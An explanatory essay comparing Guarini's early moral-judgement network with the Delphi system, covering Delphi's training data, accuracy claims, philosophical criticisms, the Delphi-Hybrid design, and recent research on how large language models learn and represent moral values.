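*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. In the first, T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), learned from a large body of text. In the second, T5 was trained on common-sense questions to produce a model called UNICORN, because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, a system needs to know about electric shocks to judge whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin.

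Delphi's developers finished its training on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million of these came from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, which covers everyday manners as well as serious wrongs. The judges were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, paid to do short online tasks. For each situation, Delphi returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

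Delphi scored 92.8% on examples it had not been trained on, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 79.5%. The gap is now mostly of historical interest, and it is less clear than it looks. Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% as a match with crowdworkers' labels, but the chart behind it shows results from a looser test, in which three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. GPT-4 also had no examples in its prompt. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from being trained on the kind of answer used in the Norm Bank.

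Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, fewer than 2,000 judgements, against 93.2% when trained on all of it. It must therefore have learned most of what it needed before this training. Guarini's network had no such earlier training.

| | Guarini's classifier (2013) | Delphi (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fixed vectors for two people, two actions and 14 motives and consequences | Short descriptions in ordinary English |
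| Number of cases | 59 for training, 267 for testing | 1.7 million judgements |
| Source of labels | Guarini, imitating a position that some people hold | Mostly educated white US crowdworkers |
| Aim | To test whether moral judgement needs principles | To predict people's moral judgements and study the limits of doing so |
| Reasons | Gives none, but Guarini examined the hidden units for them | Gives a short phrase, and a later hybrid version displays the judgements behind its verdict |

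### Bears and burdens

Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Guarini's cases have the same pattern. His network classifies "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, and the verdict changes if she kills him in self-defence but not if she kills him for money.

Contributory standards would explain both networks' verdicts. On such standards, killing counts against an act, and saving a life outweighs the killing but pleasing a child does not. But a holist could accept the same verdicts, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone how either network reaches them. Guarini looked for further evidence in his network's hidden units, while Jiang and colleagues report no comparable analysis of Delphi's internal states.

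Delphi's makers tested how added details change its verdicts, using 259 situations that they wrote by hand. For instance, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but it is okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi's accuracy on these situations was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. Whenever a detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match. This is good evidence that Delphi responds to context roughly as its human judges do, at least in the kinds of situations its makers thought of.

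The two projects also produced complementary results about training. Some of Guarini's networks could learn only with subcase training. Jiang and colleagues found that simple descriptions such as "speaking" were not enough by themselves. Training on a mix of simple and longer descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for simple ones alone, even though the mixed set was one-seventh the size.

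Graff's objection to giving a machine the relevant features applies only partly to Delphi. Nobody gave Delphi the distinction between saving and pleasing, but a user who types "killing a bear to save a child" has already selected the relevant features by mentioning the child and leaving out details such as the weather.

### What the critics said

Soon after the release, visitors to Delphi's website prompted it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Colin Allen and the philosopher Brett Karlan criticised the project in a 2022 article for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation. They reported that the first version gave a negative verdict on mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children, and that a later version gave a positive one on spending $15 million on a family's Christmas presents.

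Their more serious complaint was about the scholarship in the original *Delphi* preprint. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) had chosen a bottom-up approach over a top-down one but, according to Allen and Karlan, never mentioned that these terms came from two decades of work on machine morality, and seemed unaware of the arguments that neither approach is enough alone. The preprint does mention some predecessors in passing, including the logic program by Pereira and Saptawijaya that Danielson had admired.

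Allen argued for hybrid systems on a Carnegie Council podcast in 2022. He said that a trained network responds quickly and learns from examples, but that a worthwhile system also needs a top-down capacity to reflect on those responses. He had been making this argument since 2000. He also thought philosophers were partly to blame for being ignored, because they hedge so much and give engineers so little clear advice.

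Wallach, who co-hosted the podcast, introduced Delphi as the first serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgements. He credited it to OpenAI, but the Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen, built it. Wallach's claim that Delphi came first is also hard to reconcile with his own 2007 account of Guarini's network. Perhaps he meant the first serious attempt at a general-purpose moral judge, which would be fairer, since Guarini never tried to build one.

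Another criticism applies to any system of this kind, however accurate. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that Delphi's makers confused descriptive and normative ethics. Training such a system typically means minimising −Σ log p(j | s), where s is a situation, j is the judgement someone gave, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. At best, the result resembles a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it, but Delphi phrases its answers as verdicts about what one should do.

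Talat and colleagues think averaging makes this worse. If many people guess the weight of an ox, their average may be close to the true weight, which someone can check. Moral answers can't be checked this way, and a majority may hold a prejudice, as majorities in parts of Europe do against Roma. Societies correct such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. They also point out that many of the labels aren't moral judgements. For example, Delphi gives medical advice when it labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "it's bad".

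The points about averaging and accountability are strong. The claim that providing a moral judgement is normative regardless of context goes too far, because it would also cover Guarini's network. When his classifier returns "impermissible" for killing to escape a burden, it reproduces a view under study without telling anyone what to do. Delphi differed mostly in its presentation. Its makers put it on a public website where anyone could ask it for a ruling, and they wrote in the preprint about teaching machines from a "moral textbook".

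### The reply from Delphi's makers

By 2025 the team had changed its position considerably, and the philosopher Regina Rini and the moral psychologist Sydney Levine had joined as authors. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as half of the philosopher John Rawls's method, in which people revise general principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other. They say that machine morality will benefit from both bottom-up learning and top-down constraints, and cite *Moral Machines* in support, though they get its title and date slightly wrong.

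Delphi's developers don't cite Guarini, although they call Delphi "one of the first computational systems" with a bottom-up, descriptive framework. His network fits that description and is 15 years older. The developers cite Talat and colleagues as an example of the view that morality is too personal to teach to machines, and reply that societies agree on many moral questions. This reply doesn't address Talat and colleagues' main objection, which is that ethics is a public process of debate. Widespread agreement would not make a machine's verdict any easier to contest.

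The paper reports two experiments with hybrids. For the first, called Delphi+, the researchers selected about 78,000 queries from visitors to the website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. They then tested both versions on 8,094 statements that some group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, and Delphi+'s with 0.7%. Delphi+ is a hybrid only in a loose sense, as Jiang and colleagues more or less admit, because the researchers chose the topics but the new judgements still came from crowdworkers.

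Delphi-Hybrid, the second system, does contain explicit principles. It uses ten from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Given a description, it generates paraphrases, splits the event into parts, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds the verdicts that the principles imply, and marks every pair that clashes. Then it chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

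Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that verdict's weight, which is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases and 1 for all others. The second sum covers the clashing pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one verdict of the pair. The system therefore tries to keep as much weight as it can while removing clashes, and the majority of the verdicts it keeps decides the case. On its own, Delphi gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". Its verdicts on the paraphrases and on "mass genocide" were negative, as were the verdicts from the rules and the hybrid's final verdict.

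Accuracy rose modestly, by 3.7%, on morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank examples. But unlike Guarini's classifier, Delphi-Hybrid can compare verdicts, detect a mismatch and discard whatever fits badly. This is a limited form of reclassification, because the system compares only rewordings and parts of one case, not two different cases such as Thomson's violinist and a pregnancy.

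### How current language models learn values

Developers of current chatbots also start from a model that has learned from a vast amount of text, but they seldom teach it values through moral labels alone. One common method uses worked examples, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. Another uses comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers often model the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

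1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, credit Paul Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that such comparisons can replace a reward that programmers write by hand.

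Developers can also use written principles to train models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model also uses the principles to decide which of two answers is better.

Of these methods, training on worked examples is the closest to Guarini's, because each example gives the network a correct output to match. Comparisons also rely on human judgement, but they show only which of two answers is better, and the better answer may just be clearer or more polite. Guarini's network was also trained on judgements about what Jack did to Jill, whereas a chatbot is mostly trained on judgements about what it should write. Nothing in his network corresponds to written principles, and a model that learns from both principles and examples is a hybrid in Wallach and Allen's sense.

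These methods can produce models whose values differ from the public's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than a representative sample of US adults to the values that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. The gap was larger for more capable models. The developers' training may be responsible, but the study could not establish this, and it relied on a single human sample.

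### The same verdicts for different reasons

The Delphi preprint concluded from GPT-3's poor results that scale alone does not give language models human values. Later models have made that conclusion look much less important. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that general training on text, instructions and human feedback was enough for at least some degree of moral reasoning. Machidon and colleagues tested three leading models of late 2025 on 500 items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind the Norm Bank. The models matched the majority of human annotators between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. These scores are not directly comparable with Delphi's because the test was different and used only five annotators.

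Results vary a good deal with the question. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), every model scored 100% on Moral Stories, another of Delphi's sources, and between 67% and 84% on ETHICS. The models averaged about 31% on Social Chemistry, where they had to choose among five categories and guessing would give 20%. That is harder than deciding whether an act is acceptable.

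Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models for their reasons, which differed more than their verdicts. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that the car is stolen. Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The models' answers reflected the wrongness of the theft but not how the excuse relates to the duty. Promise-keeping also came up much less often in the models' reasons than in people's.

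Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic. They used *MoReBench* (2025), a set of dilemmas with lists of considerations that moral philosophers think a good answer should cover. When three leading models wrote such lists, they included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% in their ordinary answers. The models can evidently identify relevant considerations that they ordinarily leave out. But a model with only three billion parameters included 81%, which suggests that listing considerations is fairly easy and is little evidence of an ability to weigh them.

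A similar gap appears when models explain people's behaviour. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a doctor who either reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or stays silent. The models' judgements of when the doctor's character deserved more praise broadly matched people's, but the models rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less selfish and less hostile than people did. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1.

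Guarini looked inside his network because a verdict reveals little about the considerations behind it. Researchers now do this with far larger networks. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), researchers took pairs of nearly identical sentences. They recorded the output of certain components while a model processed one sentence, and substituted it while the model processed the other. This changed the moral answer in all 14 models. They also used controls, because such a component might respond to evaluation of any kind, or merely to the word "morally", rather than to moral content.

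Wu and Shi's experiment is closer to Guarini's main result. They trained simple detectors to read four motives from the internal states of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model. They put these readings on the same scale as the model's own ratings, with 0 for texts stating the opposite motive and 1 for texts stating the motive. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal reading for concern for others was 0.05, but the model's rating was 0.79. For selfishness and the wish to harm, the two measures did not reliably differ.

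Guarini had found a similar mismatch between his network's internal state and its verdict in the unusual burden case. Both findings depend on how the researchers chose to measure the internal state. Guarini used a distance, while Wu and Shi used the detectors. Wu and Shi also altered that state and observed how the ratings changed. When they pushed it towards a hostile or selfish motive, both of those ratings reached the human level. The rating for duty hardly changed until the push was strong enough to make the other ratings overshoot that level.
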